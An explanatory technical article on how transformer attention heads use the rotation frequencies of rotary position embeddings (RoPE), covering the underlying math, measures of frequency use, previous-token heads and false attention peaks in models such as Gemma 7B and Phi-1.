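# How attention heads use the rotation frequencies of rotary position embeddings

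## Rotary position embedding and the attention score

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, information about the order of the words it processes. Jianlin Su developed it in a series of blog posts and a preprint in 2021. The same year, EleutherAI, an open research group, published a walkthrough called *Rotary Embeddings* to bring it to a wider academic audience. The Llama and Gemma models use RoPE, as do most of the Qwen models. RoPE rotates parts of two vectors inside the model through angles proportional to a token's position, and the parts rotate at very different speeds. Trained models use these speeds unequally, and researchers have been trying to work out which components rely on which speeds and for what purpose.

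### Queries, keys and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention, and each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get that token's query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the other token's value the head copies.

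That dot product is the logit. Models divide each logit by √d, where d is the head dimension (the number of entries in the query vector), though many papers omit this factor to keep the notation short. The softmax function then turns the scaled logits into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Because of the exponential, a key whose scaled logit is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight, and one whose scaled logit is 5 higher gets about 150 times. The weights depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them.

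Models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity and so makes its attention weight zero. Each query therefore attends only to keys at its own position or earlier.

A plain dot product does not depend on token order. If two earlier tokens swap places and their keys stay the same, their logits stay the same too. Attention without any added positional information is called NoPE, for "no positional encoding". NoPE models still get some information about order from the causal mask, because the first token can attend to only one key and the hundredth can attend to a hundred. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, cite a proof that a transformer could in principle recover absolute position from the mask alone. They doubt that this matters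 much in practice, because the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it.

### The rotation

RoPE cuts each query and key into two-coordinate pieces, the rotary pairs. A head of dimension d has d/2 of them if all its coordinates rotate. Numbering starts at 0, and pair i has the frequency

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$$

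in radians per token, where b is a constant called the base, by default 10,000. A counterclockwise turn through an angle α has the 2×2 matrix

$$R(\alpha) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

which leaves a vector's length alone. For a token at position m, RoPE multiplies pair i of the query and of the key by R(mθᵢ), and so turns the pair through the angle mθᵢ. Values do not rotate, a point explicit in *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026), so within a head the rotation affects where the head attends and has no effect on the content of what it copies.

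Each token rotates by its absolute position, yet the logit depends only on relative distance. Take one pair, with a query q at position m and a key k at position n, and let p = m − n be the distance back from query to key:

$$\begin{aligned}
\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) &= q^{\top} R(m\theta)^{\top} R(n\theta)\, k \\
&= q^{\top} R(-m\theta)\, R(n\theta)\, k \\
&= q^{\top} R(-p\theta)\, k
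\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and the third holds because successive rotations add their angles. Moving both tokens fifty positions later rotates both vectors by the same extra amount, so the angle between them does not change.

Rotation is a less arbitrary choice than it may seem. A machine-learning researcher at the trading firm Jane Street asked which position encodings are linear in the query and key, depend only on relative position and vary continuously. Any such encoding must be a matrix exponential, which leaves only a few families: rotation at constant speed, exponential decay with distance, no change at all (NoPE), combinations of these, and a class with polynomial terms. The conditions exclude schemes that simply add a penalty to the logit, although one of these, ALiBi, fits the polynomial class if the query and key get extra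 coordinates.

### The score as a sum of cosines

The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Let φᵢ be the counterclockwise angle from query to key in pair i before any rotation. RoPE changes that angle to φᵢ − θᵢp, and the logit at distance p is the sum over all rotary pairs:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \sum_{i} |q_i|\,|k_i|\cos(\varphi_i - \theta_i p)$$

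In this formula, the product of the two lengths is the most a pair can add to or subtract from the logit. The query-key angle φ determines the distance at which the pair's contribution peaks. The peak occurs when θp equals φ and repeats after every full turn.

The cosine in a term can depend on content as well as position. The query and key come from the tokens, so φ can vary with content as much as the lengths do. In *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, Wendler (2025) labels the lengths as the content part and the cosine as the positional part, but does so in a worked case where the query and key are the same vector. In that case φ is zero, so the cosine depends only on position.

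The sign inside the cosine depends on the direction in which the angle between query and key is measured. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) writes each pair's contribution as a cos(θp) + b sin(θp), with a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁. These coefficients equal |q||k|cos φ and |q||k|sin φ, where φ is the angle from query to key, so the sum is |q||k|cos(φ − θp). *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) correctly has a plus sign because it measures the angle from key to query.

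The plus sign in equation 14 of Jonasson (2025), *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, is inconsistent with the rest of that paper. Jonasson observes that in the model Phi-1 the heads with the largest vectors in pair 0 have φ near 1 radian, and concludes that they favour the previous token. This is correct with a minus sign, since pair 0 turns 1 radian per token and cos(1 − 1) = 1 at distance one, whereas a plus sign gives cos 2, about −0.42. Jonasson also derives a lower bound on φ for slow pairs whose contribution stays below its starting value across the whole context, φ > π + θp_max/2, where p_max is the context length. This bound follows from the minus sign. With a plus sign, any angle between π and 2π would make the contribution rise from the first token on. Jonasson's measured angles can therefore be used unchanged in the formula with a minus sign.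 From here on, φ is always the angle from query to key.

### How long a full turn takes

A pair with frequency θ completes a turn every 2π/θ tokens. That number is its period, and some papers call it the wavelength. Periods grow geometrically from one pair to the next, and for a head of dimension 128, with 64 pairs, they cover a very wide range:

| Pair | Frequency, base 10,000 | Period in tokens, base 10,000 | Frequency, base 500,000 | Period in tokens, base 500,000 |
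|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.038 | 167 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 0.0014 | 4,440 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 6,280 | 0.000053 | 118,000 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,400 | 0.0000025 | 2.6 million |

Llama 3 uses the larger base. Raising the base slows every pair except pair 0, and slows the later pairs most.

In a later post on extending the context of trained models, EleutherAI pointed out that a pair's period matters in relation to the context length. If the period is shorter than the context, token positions fill the whole circle. If it is longer, they cover only an arc, and the model is never trained on the rest of the circle. With a context of 8,192 tokens and base 10,000, 50 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn. At base 500,000, only 35 do. Pair 63 covers about 15% of a turn at base 10,000 and 0.3% at base 500,000. Whether a pair is "slow" therefore depends on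 the base and the context length, and the same pair number can behave quite differently in two models.

### Partial rotation and shared keys

Many models rotate only some of the coordinates. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, list the rotated share as 25% in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Qwen3-Next, 40% in Phi-2, 50% in GLM-4.5 and Nemotron-4-340B, and 100% in the Llama series. The unrotated coordinates contribute an ordinary dot product to the logit, the same at every distance.

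Models that rotate the same percentage of their coordinates can have different frequencies. Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which keeps the usual frequencies for the fastest fraction p of the pairs and leaves the rest unrotated. (This p is unrelated to the distance p.) Setting it to 1 gives ordinary RoPE, and setting it to 0 gives NoPE. Phi-1 instead rotates 32 of the 64 coordinates in each head and spreads the full range of frequencies over those 32, so the exponent is −2i/32. Jonasson's formula has the head dimension, 64, in place of 32, but the paper's own results require 32. Pair 12 covers less than half a turn over Phi-1's 2,048-token context, which fits a period of about 6,280 tokens. With 64 in the exponent, the period would be about 200 tokens and the pair would turn about ten times.

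According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 models use full RoPE with base 10,000 in their local layers, which attend only to a limited window, and p-RoPE with p = 0.25 and base 1,000,000 in their global layers, which attend to the whole context. In the 31-billion-parameter version, the global heads have dimension 512, so 64 of 256 pairs rotate. By the definition of p-RoPE, the slowest of those 64 has a period of about 190 tokens. If Google had spread the full range of frequencies over the same 64 pairs, as in Phi-1, the slowest would have a period of about five million tokens.

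One reason to rotate only part of each key is to save memory. In the global layers of the larger Gemma 4 models, keys are reused as values, and the rotation changes only 128 of a key's 512 coordinates. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) describes a cache that can therefore store 640 numbers per head and token, instead of the 1,024 needed for separate keys and values.

Some recent designs mix these options by layer. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, the Marin base model of November 2026 rotates half of each head in its local layers and uses NoPE in its global ones. Mistral's trillion-parameter model of October 2026 alternates three LeRoPE layers with one NoPE layer. In LeRoPE, a method from Karypis and colleagues, training adjusts the rotation frequencies.

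Many models also save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Gemma 4 31B has 32 query heads per layer, with 16 key heads in the local layers and 4 in the global ones, so each group of eight query heads in a global layer shares the same keys. Any difference in the frequencies those eight heads use must come from their queries. DeepSeek-V2-Lite goes further and uses a single rotating key for all the query heads in a layer.

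### Where the pairs sit in memory

To measure frequency use, one has to know which two coordinates form a pair, and there are two conventions. The interleaved (GPT-J) layout pairs coordinates 2i and 2i + 1. The half-split (GPT-NeoX) layout pairs coordinates i and i + d/2, where d is the rotated width. EleutherAI's walkthrough has code for both. According to *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), most current models use the half-split layout, but the paper uses the interleaved layout for its own theory because it is easier to write down.

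The choice makes no difference to what a model can compute, since it only reorders the rows of the query and key matrices. For an analyst it matters a good deal. In a fully rotated head of dimension 128 at base 10,000, coordinate 64 belongs to pair 0 in the half-split layout, with a period of 6.3 tokens. In the interleaved layout it belongs to pair 32, with a period of 628. Partial rotation adds further variants:

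| Model | Head dimension | Rotated coordinates | Which coordinates form a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 128 | 128 | i and i + 64 |
| Phi-1 | 64 | 32 | i and i + 16, in the first 32 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 192 | 64 | neighbours, in the last 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B, global layers | 512 | 128 | i and i + 256, for i from 0 to 63 |

The Gemma row is based on *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which describes an inference engine that pairs coordinates across the full head and then rotates only the first quarter of the pairs. Assuming that the rotated coordinates are the first 128 would get half of them wrong.

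Such mistakes can go unnoticed. *Leyline* (2026), a system that edits stored keys, at first hard-coded the half-split layout and was then run on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which is interleaved. The cosine part of each rotation was correct, but the sine part was wrong. Because the sine of a small angle is close to zero, the error was invisible for small shifts in position and grew with larger ones.

### The claim about fast and slow pairs

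Most work on the subject is organised around the idea that heads use fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content. The geometry makes this plausible. Moving a key by one token rotates pair 0 by 57 degrees, so a match between the meanings of two tokens could hardly persist in that pair, but a head can use the sharp change to pick out one exact distance. A slow pair hardly rotates over the same step, so a match in it holds at almost any key position.

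Barbero and colleagues proposed the claim after studying Gemma 7B, and they are more confident about the fast pairs than the slow ones. For the fast pairs, they identify particular heads that attend by position and prove that RoPE allows such heads to be arbitrarily sharp. They only "suspect" that the slow pairs, where most of the model's query and key length lies, play a semantic role. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) supports the claim with a test that permutes the tokens and checks whether attention follows them or stays at the old positions. When each frequency was tested separately, attention generally stayed at the old positions for fast frequencies and followed the tokens for slow ones, although at the very highest frequencies some heads scored high for both behaviors because their attention was uniform.

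Wu and colleagues object that a pair which responds weakly to position still responds to it. A low frequency also changes the logit with distance, just more gradually, and they argue that training picks frequencies to match the distances over which the data has structure. Their objection is weaker when the base is larger. At base 10,000, pair 63 of a 128-dimensional head rotates by 54 degrees over 8,192 tokens. If the query and key are perfectly aligned in that pair at distance zero, its contribution to the logit is about 40% smaller at 8,192 tokens. At base 500,000, it is 0.02% smaller.

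## How to measure which frequencies a head uses

A slow pair can help a head match content, make it favour some distances over others, or do almost nothing, and we can't tell which from the pair's speed alone. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a head relies on each pair. The simplest measures require only the lengths of queries and keys. More demanding ones involve swapping parts of the prompt or recomputing the attention weights with one pair altered. These measures can give very different results for the same head, often because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

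### Vector lengths and the map of Gemma 7B

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a pair contributes at most |q||k| to the logit, so a pair with very short queries and keys can't change the logit much. Barbero and colleagues based a measure on this bound. They ran text through a model and averaged the length (norm) of each pair over tokens, for both queries and keys. Rotation preserves length, so the measurement can be made before or after it.

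The first map covered Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 rotary pairs each, and showed query and key lengths averaged over ten Shakespeare quotes and the 16 heads in each layer. In every layer the slow pairs had much longer queries and keys than the rest, while the fast pairs had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. In a separate map of the first layer's heads, heads 5 and 8 had unusually long keys in the fast pairs. Both are positional heads, with head 5 attending to the current token and head 8 to the one before it. Many heads also had frequency bands, especially among the slow pairs. These bands are small groups of neighbouring pairs with much longer queries and keys than the others.

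Barbero and colleagues used value vectors as a control. These have the same number of coordinates as queries and keys but do not rotate, and when cut into pairs in the same way, they showed no pattern across the pairs. Barbero and colleagues concluded that RoPE causes the pattern in queries and keys by leading training to shrink the medium and fast pairs that are of little use. Query lengths had nearly the same profile on an Italian prompt, a Chinese prompt, Python code and additions of large numbers.

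The bound can be very loose, as Barbero and colleagues' figures for two positional heads show. They compared logits with the product of the full query and key lengths, dividing both by √d. In head 5, the logit for the current token reached 70 to 81% of the bound across six tokens. In head 8, the logit for the previous token reached only 18 to 45%, although that is the token the head attends to. Averaging queries and keys separately loses more information, since a long query has little effect when paired with a short key.

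Short pairs may still affect attention, because softmax can turn even a small difference between logits into a large one between weights. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the middle pairs in Gemma 7B, which are much shorter than the slow ones but not zero, could still have an effect.

### Energy

Wu and colleagues wanted a measure taken from the attention score itself. They took the coefficients a and b of a pair's cosine and sine terms and defined the pair's energy as its mean squared amplitude over inputs and token pairs:

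$$E_i = \mathbb{E}\big[a_i^2 + b_i^2\big]$$

The coefficients equal |q||k|cos φ and |q||k|sin φ, so their squares add up to |q|²|k|² and the angle drops out. Energy is therefore the mean square of the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and contains no more information about direction than the lengths do. It improves on averaging query and key lengths separately because it multiplies the two lengths for each query–key combination before averaging. Squaring also exaggerates differences between pairs, so a plot of energy will look more concentrated than a plot of lengths for the same head. If one pair's queries and keys are both twice as long as another's, its bound is four times as large and its energy sixteen times as large.

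Dividing each energy by the total gives every pair a share ωᵢ. Wu and colleagues condense these shares into a single effective frequency:

$$\theta_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i \ln\theta_i\Big)$$

The effective frequency is a geometric mean, so it can fall at a frequency where the head has no energy. For example, a head with half its energy at frequency 1 and half at 0.0001 has an effective frequency of 0.01.

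Wu and colleagues used energy to check whether the preference for slow pairs comes from training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with random initial weights, energy was spread almost evenly over the pairs. In the trained model most of it was in slow pairs, so training produces the preference. The distribution was much the same for general instructions and for school mathematics problems.

### A worked example

You can't tell from length or energy whether a pair changes the attention weights. Suppose a head has only two rotary pairs, every token has the same query and key, and the current token can attend to itself and the three tokens before it. The slow pair has frequency 0.0001, φ = 0 and |q||k| = 40. The fast pair has frequency 1, φ = 1 and |q||k| = 4. Both products include the division by √d.

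| Distance | Slow pair adds | Fast pair adds | Weight with both pairs | Weight without slow pair | Weight without fast pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.00 | 2.16 | 12% | 12% | 25% |
| 1 | 40.00 | 4.00 | 76% | 76% | 25% |
| 2 | 40.00 | 2.16 | 12% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 40.00 | −1.66 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 25% |

This head is a previous-token head, and its attention pattern comes entirely from the fast pair. The slow pair adds the same 40 to every logit, to within 0.000002, and a constant shift doesn't change the softmax output. The bound, energy and effective frequency wrongly suggest that the head relies on slow rotation. The slow pair's bound is ten times as large as the fast pair's, the slow pair has 99% of the energy, and the effective frequency is 0.00011, a period of about 57,000 tokens.

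### The mean curve over distance

Jonasson used a measure that does include the angle. It replaces all of a head's queries with their mean q̄ and all of its keys with their mean k̄, and then follows the logit as the distance grows:

$$D(p) = \sum_i |\bar q_i|\,|\bar k_i|\cos(\bar\varphi_i - \theta_i p)$$

Here φ̄ᵢ is the angle from the mean query to the mean key in pair i. The means must come from vectors before rotation, because rotation spreads a fast pair's vectors around the circle, and they would then average to almost zero. Dividing D(p) by √d and applying softmax gives the attention pattern that distance alone would produce.

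The mean of a set of vectors can be much shorter than their average length. If a pair's queries are all long but point in every direction, their mean is close to zero and the pair contributes almost nothing to the curve. In Phi-1, Jonasson found that pairs with longer mean vectors also had angles that varied less, so the mean represents the individual vectors reasonably well for the pairs that dominate the curve.

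Splitting each query and key into its mean and a deviation, δq or δk, makes it clear what the curve omits. Over a long text, the average logit at distance p is

$$D(p) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\delta q_i^{\top} R(-p\theta_i)\,\delta k_i\big]$$

The second term is large when particular queries match particular keys, which is what a content-matching head needs. Such a head can have a flat mean curve and still attend very selectively.

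How much this matters depends on how tightly the vectors cluster. *TriAttention* (2026), which discards stored keys to save memory, relies on the same approximation. When queries and keys lie close to their centres, the centres alone predict which distances a head prefers. According to a follow-up note, *Precomputing the Future-Offset Average in TriAttention* (2026), queries and keys in Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 cluster tightly before rotation, around nonzero centres that barely move with position or input.

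Jonasson's main example is a Phi-1 head that resembles the worked example at short range. Pair 12 has the longest mean vectors in the head and contributes about −35 at distance zero, before the division by √64. When Jonasson left it out of the sum, the curve moved up but kept its shape to about 50 tokens back, so softmax would give the same weights among those tokens. The shape changed further back. Without pair 12, the other pairs would come back into phase at certain distances, and the head would attend to tokens there. The same pair can therefore be irrelevant among nearby tokens but essential for suppressing distant ones, and no single length or energy can capture this.

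Even so, the constant shift holds only for the average key. The same head has two attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention whatever the content. They are an end-of-text marker and the first line break, and of more than 800 tokens, only these two have keys that get a positive contribution from pair 12. Deleting the pair would lower the sinks' logits and raise those of the other tokens nearby, so the attention pattern could change even where the mean curve keeps its shape. Jonasson notes that the method misses such outliers. *TriAttention* avoids part of the problem when it scores stored keys, because it averages only the queries and uses each key as it is, which gives each sink its own curve.

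### Swapping blocks of the prompt

The permutation test in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* uses two definitions. A head acts positionally on an input if the logit at each earlier position stays the same no matter which of the earlier tokens is there. It acts symbolically (by content) if each earlier token keeps the same logit no matter which earlier position it is in. Both definitions apply to a head on a particular input. A NoPE head acts symbolically on every input, but any RoPE head acts positionally on an input whose earlier keys are all identical.

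A head can do both at once only if it gives every earlier token the same logit. The paper proves an approximate version of this, the exclusion principle. Let a(k, j) be the logit that token k would get at position j, so that the actual logits are a(j, j). For two earlier positions j and k drawn independently at random,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[a(j,j)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(a(k,j)-a(j,j))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(a(j,k)-a(j,j))^2\big]$$

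The first term on the right is the average squared change when another token occupies position j, and is zero for a purely positional head. The second is the average squared change when token j moves to another position, and is zero for a purely symbolic head.

The proof uses the fact that the variance of the actual logits is half the mean squared difference between a(j, j) and a(k, k). Replacing token j with token k at position j, then moving token k to its own position, changes a(j, j) into a(k, k). Since (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y², these two steps give the two terms on the right. If both terms are small, the logits hardly vary and attention over the earlier tokens is nearly uniform.

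To score real heads, the researchers wrote prompts with 256 blocks, each pairing a name with a favourite colour, followed by a question about one of the names. They chose nine evenly spaced blocks, swapped them two at a time, and recorded the average attention from the last token to each swapped block. Let the averages at the two places be (x, y) before a swap and (x′, y′) after it. For each swap, the positional score is the cosine similarity between (x′, y′) and (x, y), and the symbolic score is the cosine similarity between (x′, y′) and (y, x). The researchers then averaged each score over the swaps, giving more weight to swaps between blocks that had received very different attention before the swap.

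The same procedure works for a single rotary pair. The researchers applied softmax to only that pair's contribution to the logits and scored the result as if the pair were a complete head.

Attention weights are positive, so the cosine similarity used in these scores can be high even when attention is far from uniform. If a purely positional head gives one block twice the weight of another, the positional score for swapping them is 1, but the symbolic score is still 0.8. With a ratio of ten to one, the symbolic score falls to 0.2. The exclusion principle bounds the variance of logits, so it does not apply directly to these scores, which measure the similarity of attention weights.

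The position of the query limits what the test can detect. At the end of the prompt, a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on the question, which the swaps don't move. The scores then compare only the small weights left on the blocks, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on their overall size. The definitions require only a change of position, but swapping text may also change a block's key vectors in later layers, because earlier layers mix information between tokens.

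The scores for a single pair don't measure how much that pair matters to the head. A pair with very short queries and keys adds almost nothing to any logit, so its own softmax is nearly uniform and it scores high on both measures whatever its speed. The slow pair in the worked example would also score high on both, despite its length. The researchers also had to look at key lengths to explain why one head in Gemma 2 2B scored fairly high on both. Most of the head's key length was in the slowest pairs, which explained its symbolic score, and some was spread over intermediate pairs, which explained its positional score.

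### Deleting or freezing one pair

The most direct test of a pair's effect on attention is to change the pair and recompute the weights. Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, proposed two scores of this kind. The RoPE Frequency Importance Score (RFIS) deletes one pair's contribution from every logit and leaves all the others alone. RoPE Positional Dependence (RPD) keeps the pair but stops its rotation, so that it contributes the same amount at every distance as it would at distance zero. If z is the original scaled logit for a key at distance p, the altered logits are

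$$\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{RFIS}} &= z - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,|q_i||k_i|\cos(\varphi_i-\theta_i p)\\
z_{\text{RPD}} &= z - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,|q_i||k_i|\cos(\varphi_i-\theta_i p) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,|q_i||k_i|\cos\varphi_i
\end{aligned}$$

Both scores compare the attention weights before the change, P, with those after it, P′, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the two distributions, the score is

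$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_j \Big(P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + P'_j\ln\frac{P'_j}{M_j}\Big)$$

It is 0 if the weights do not change and would be 1 if the two distributions had no tokens in common. In the worked example, the slow pair scores 0 on both RFIS and RPD. The fast pair scores about 0.25 on both, because deleting the pair and freezing it both make attention uniform.

The two scores are most useful together. If deleting a pair changes attention a lot but freezing it changes little, the head uses the pair but does not need it to rotate. If both changes are large, the rotation matters. Shi and colleagues argue that lengths cannot separate these two cases, and they found that Gemma 7B depends strongly on rotation in much of the region of long, slow pairs.

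The measurements used 100 long passages from books, cut to 32,768 tokens for the Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B and to 8,192 for Gemma 7B. The scores cover only the last 128 queries in each passage, so they describe how heads behave with a long context and would not show whether a head behaves differently near the start of a text. The scores are also averages over queries, so a pair that is vital for only a few queries can score low.

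Deleting pairs one at a time can understate the importance of redundant pairs. Suppose two slow pairs each add 10 to the logit of one matching key and nothing to the logits of a thousand other keys. The matching key gets nearly all the attention. Deleting either pair alone still leaves it with 96%, so both pairs have a low RFIS. Deleting both reduces its share to 0.1%.

Freezing a pair to measure RPD can create a match as well as remove positional information. If a key would align perfectly with the query at distance zero but is a quarter turn away, the pair adds nothing to that key's logit. Deleting the pair leaves the logit unchanged, but freezing it raises the logit by the full |q||k|/√d. A high RPD can therefore mean either that the head was using the pair to find a position or that rotation was preventing a content match from raising the logit.

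Finally, both scores measure changes only in the attention weights. If attention moves from one token to another with the same value vector, RFIS and RPD include that change, even though the head's output stays the same.

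## How fast rotations point a head at a fixed distance

In the earlier example with two rotary pairs, the fast pair turned 1 radian per token and had a query-key angle of 1 radian, so its contribution peaked at the previous token. A head can set the query-key angle of every pair so that all their contributions peak at the same distance. It then attends to that distance whatever the text contains, and many heads in trained models come close to this.

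### Building a previous-token head

Barbero and colleagues prove that RoPE allows such a head by constructing one. Give every token the same query ψ. Give every token the same key too, made from ψ by turning each pair counterclockwise through one token's rotation, so that pair i of the key is R(θᵢ)ψᵢ. The query-key angle in pair i is then θᵢ, and the logit at distance p is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \sum_i |\psi_i|^2 \cos\big(\theta_i(1-p)\big)$$

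The previous token is one position earlier, so RoPE rotates its key one step less than the query. The extra rotation built into the key cancels this difference, so at distance one every cosine equals 1 and the logit is at its maximum.

No other distance gives an equally high logit, because a tie would require every pair to complete a whole number of turns over some whole number of steps. The frequencies are fractional powers of a whole number, so they are algebraic (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients). Since π is not algebraic, no pair ever returns exactly to its starting angle. The previous token therefore has strictly the highest logit, and for any fixed context length, a long enough ψ brings its attention weight arbitrarily close to 1.

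The proof holds for any frequency, but in practice the fast pairs produce nearly all of the difference in logits between the previous token and its neighbours. In a head of dimension 128 with base 10,000, where every pair of ψ has length 6.4, the previous token gets about a thousand times the weight of each of the tokens next to it after the logits are divided by √d. The eight fastest of the 64 pairs supply about 90% of that difference in logits. With a single pair of frequency 0.0001, the previous token's scaled logit would have to be about 460 million for it to get ten times the weight of each neighbour.

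Turning the key through r steps instead of one, so that φᵢ = rθᵢ, aims the head at distance r. For r = 3, the angle is 3 radians in a pair with frequency 1 and 0.3 radians in a pair with frequency 0.1. For r = 0, queries and keys are equal and each token attends to itself. Barbero and colleagues call this a diagonal head, because its weights lie on the diagonal of the attention map, a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key.

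The construction needs different tokens to produce identical queries, so Wendler assumes that every token's vector has one component with the same constant value. The key matrix W_K uses only that component. The query matrix is αR(−1)W_K, which turns the query back one step instead of turning the key forward. The factor α sets how sharp the attention is. Wendler builds the head for 20 tokens with α at 1, 10 and 100, and remarks that real previous-token heads usually look like the α = 100 version.

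### Why a single NoPE head cannot do it

A head without rotation (NoPE) can't act as a diagonal head, which puts nearly all of a token's attention on the token itself, or as a previous-token head, which puts it on the token before. A counterexample is a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) followed by the same word twice. The two copies enter the head as identical vectors, so they have identical keys. The third token's query gives both the same logit, and softmax gives both the same weight. BOS also gets some weight, so each copy gets less than half, however long the head's query and key vectors are.

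Barbero and colleagues limit this result to a single head in isolation. Several layers together can get around it, because the causal mask gives the two copies different sets of tokens to attend to. If a head in the first layer attends uniformly, BOS gets half of the first copy's attention and a third of the second's. Their vectors then differ, so a head in a later layer can distinguish them. This depends on BOS, because if all the tokens were identical, every weighted average of their values would be identical too, and adding layers would not separate the copies. Gemma 7B has previous-token heads in its first layer, where no earlier head could have made the copies differ.

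### False peaks

A pair can come very close to its starting angle, though it never returns to it exactly. Seven full turns are 43.98 radians, so a pair with frequency 1 is almost back where it started after 44 tokens. If a head uses only this pair and aims at distance one, the token at distance 45 gets cos(44) ≈ 0.9998 of the maximum score. To give the previous token ten times the weight of the token at distance 45, the head would need a scaled logit of about 15,000.

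Adding slower pairs breaks the tie. The table gives the scores when each pair can contribute at most 1.

| Distance | Frequency 1 alone | With 0.316 added | With 0.1 added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.54 | 1.49 | 2.49 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.63 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| 120 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 2.71 |

The pair at 0.316 adds only about 0.22 to the score at distance 45, which removes the false peak there. At distance 20, both pairs are nearly back in phase, and the token scores 98% of the maximum. Adding the pair at 0.1 removes this peak but leaves a weaker one at distance 120. With all 64 pairs at equal length, the token at distance 45 scores about 54% of the maximum, while the token next to the target scores 97% and is the stronger competitor.

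Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *WavePrune* that no choice of frequencies removes all false peaks. If all queries are equal and all keys are equal, then for any tolerance, infinitely many distances have logits within that tolerance of the highest. The proof divides each pair's circle into small arcs and records which arc each pair occupies at each position. There are finitely many combinations of arcs and infinitely many positions, so some combination recurs infinitely often. Shifting by the gap between two positions with the same combination brings every pair almost back to where it was, so adding that gap to the best distance barely changes the logit.

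The theorem gives no useful limit on how soon this happens. With ten arcs per circle and 64 pairs, there are 10⁶⁴ combinations, so the guaranteed repeat could lie far beyond any context. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the basic bound is vacuous at practical head sizes, and they prove a stronger version that accounts for how few pairs a head relies on. As in the table, a head with only a few active pairs has false peaks at much shorter distances.

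Du and colleagues found such peaks in a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. Averaged over 100 book passages of 4,096 tokens, much of the head's attention went to the previous token, but a considerable part went to tokens at many other fixed distances. On the attention map, these distances appear as faint lines parallel to the previous-token line, which the paper calls "ghost" sub-diagonals. Their fix, WavePrune, drops a pair's contribution for any key more than one period away. It removed the faint lines and, without retraining, raised Qwen3-8B's average score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, from 35.7 to 40.0. Three other models improved by 0.5 to 1.2 points, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2.

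The benchmark gains can't all be credited to cleaner positional heads, because WavePrune also removes noise from the fast pairs in heads that match content over long distances. Du and colleagues isolated the local effect in a smaller experiment. They trained small models on number sequences in which each term depends only on the four before it, then doubled the sequence length. Attention to nearby tokens kept 82.8% of its former level with WavePrune and 76.7% without it.

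A slow pair whose period exceeds the context avoids the problem because its rotation never repeats within the context, and *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) treats the slowest pair as the global reference for that reason. However, such a slow pair hardly distinguishes neighbouring positions. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) separates two failures described in earlier work: position aliasing, where a query and key get equal scores at two distances, and position inversion, where they score higher far apart than close together. A previous-token head depends on a small inversion, since its logit has to be higher at distance one than at distance zero.

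### Diagonal and previous-token heads in Gemma 7B and Phi-1

If a trained head used the construction exactly, its logit at the target distance would equal the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the product of the query and key lengths. As noted earlier, Gemma 7B's first-layer diagonal head comes much closer to this bound than its previous-token head does. A diagonal head in the last layer comes closer still, reaching 80 to 91% of the bound over five tokens. Barbero and colleagues expected the previous-token head to fall further short because it has to learn a different angle for every pair, while a diagonal head only has to make queries and keys alike.

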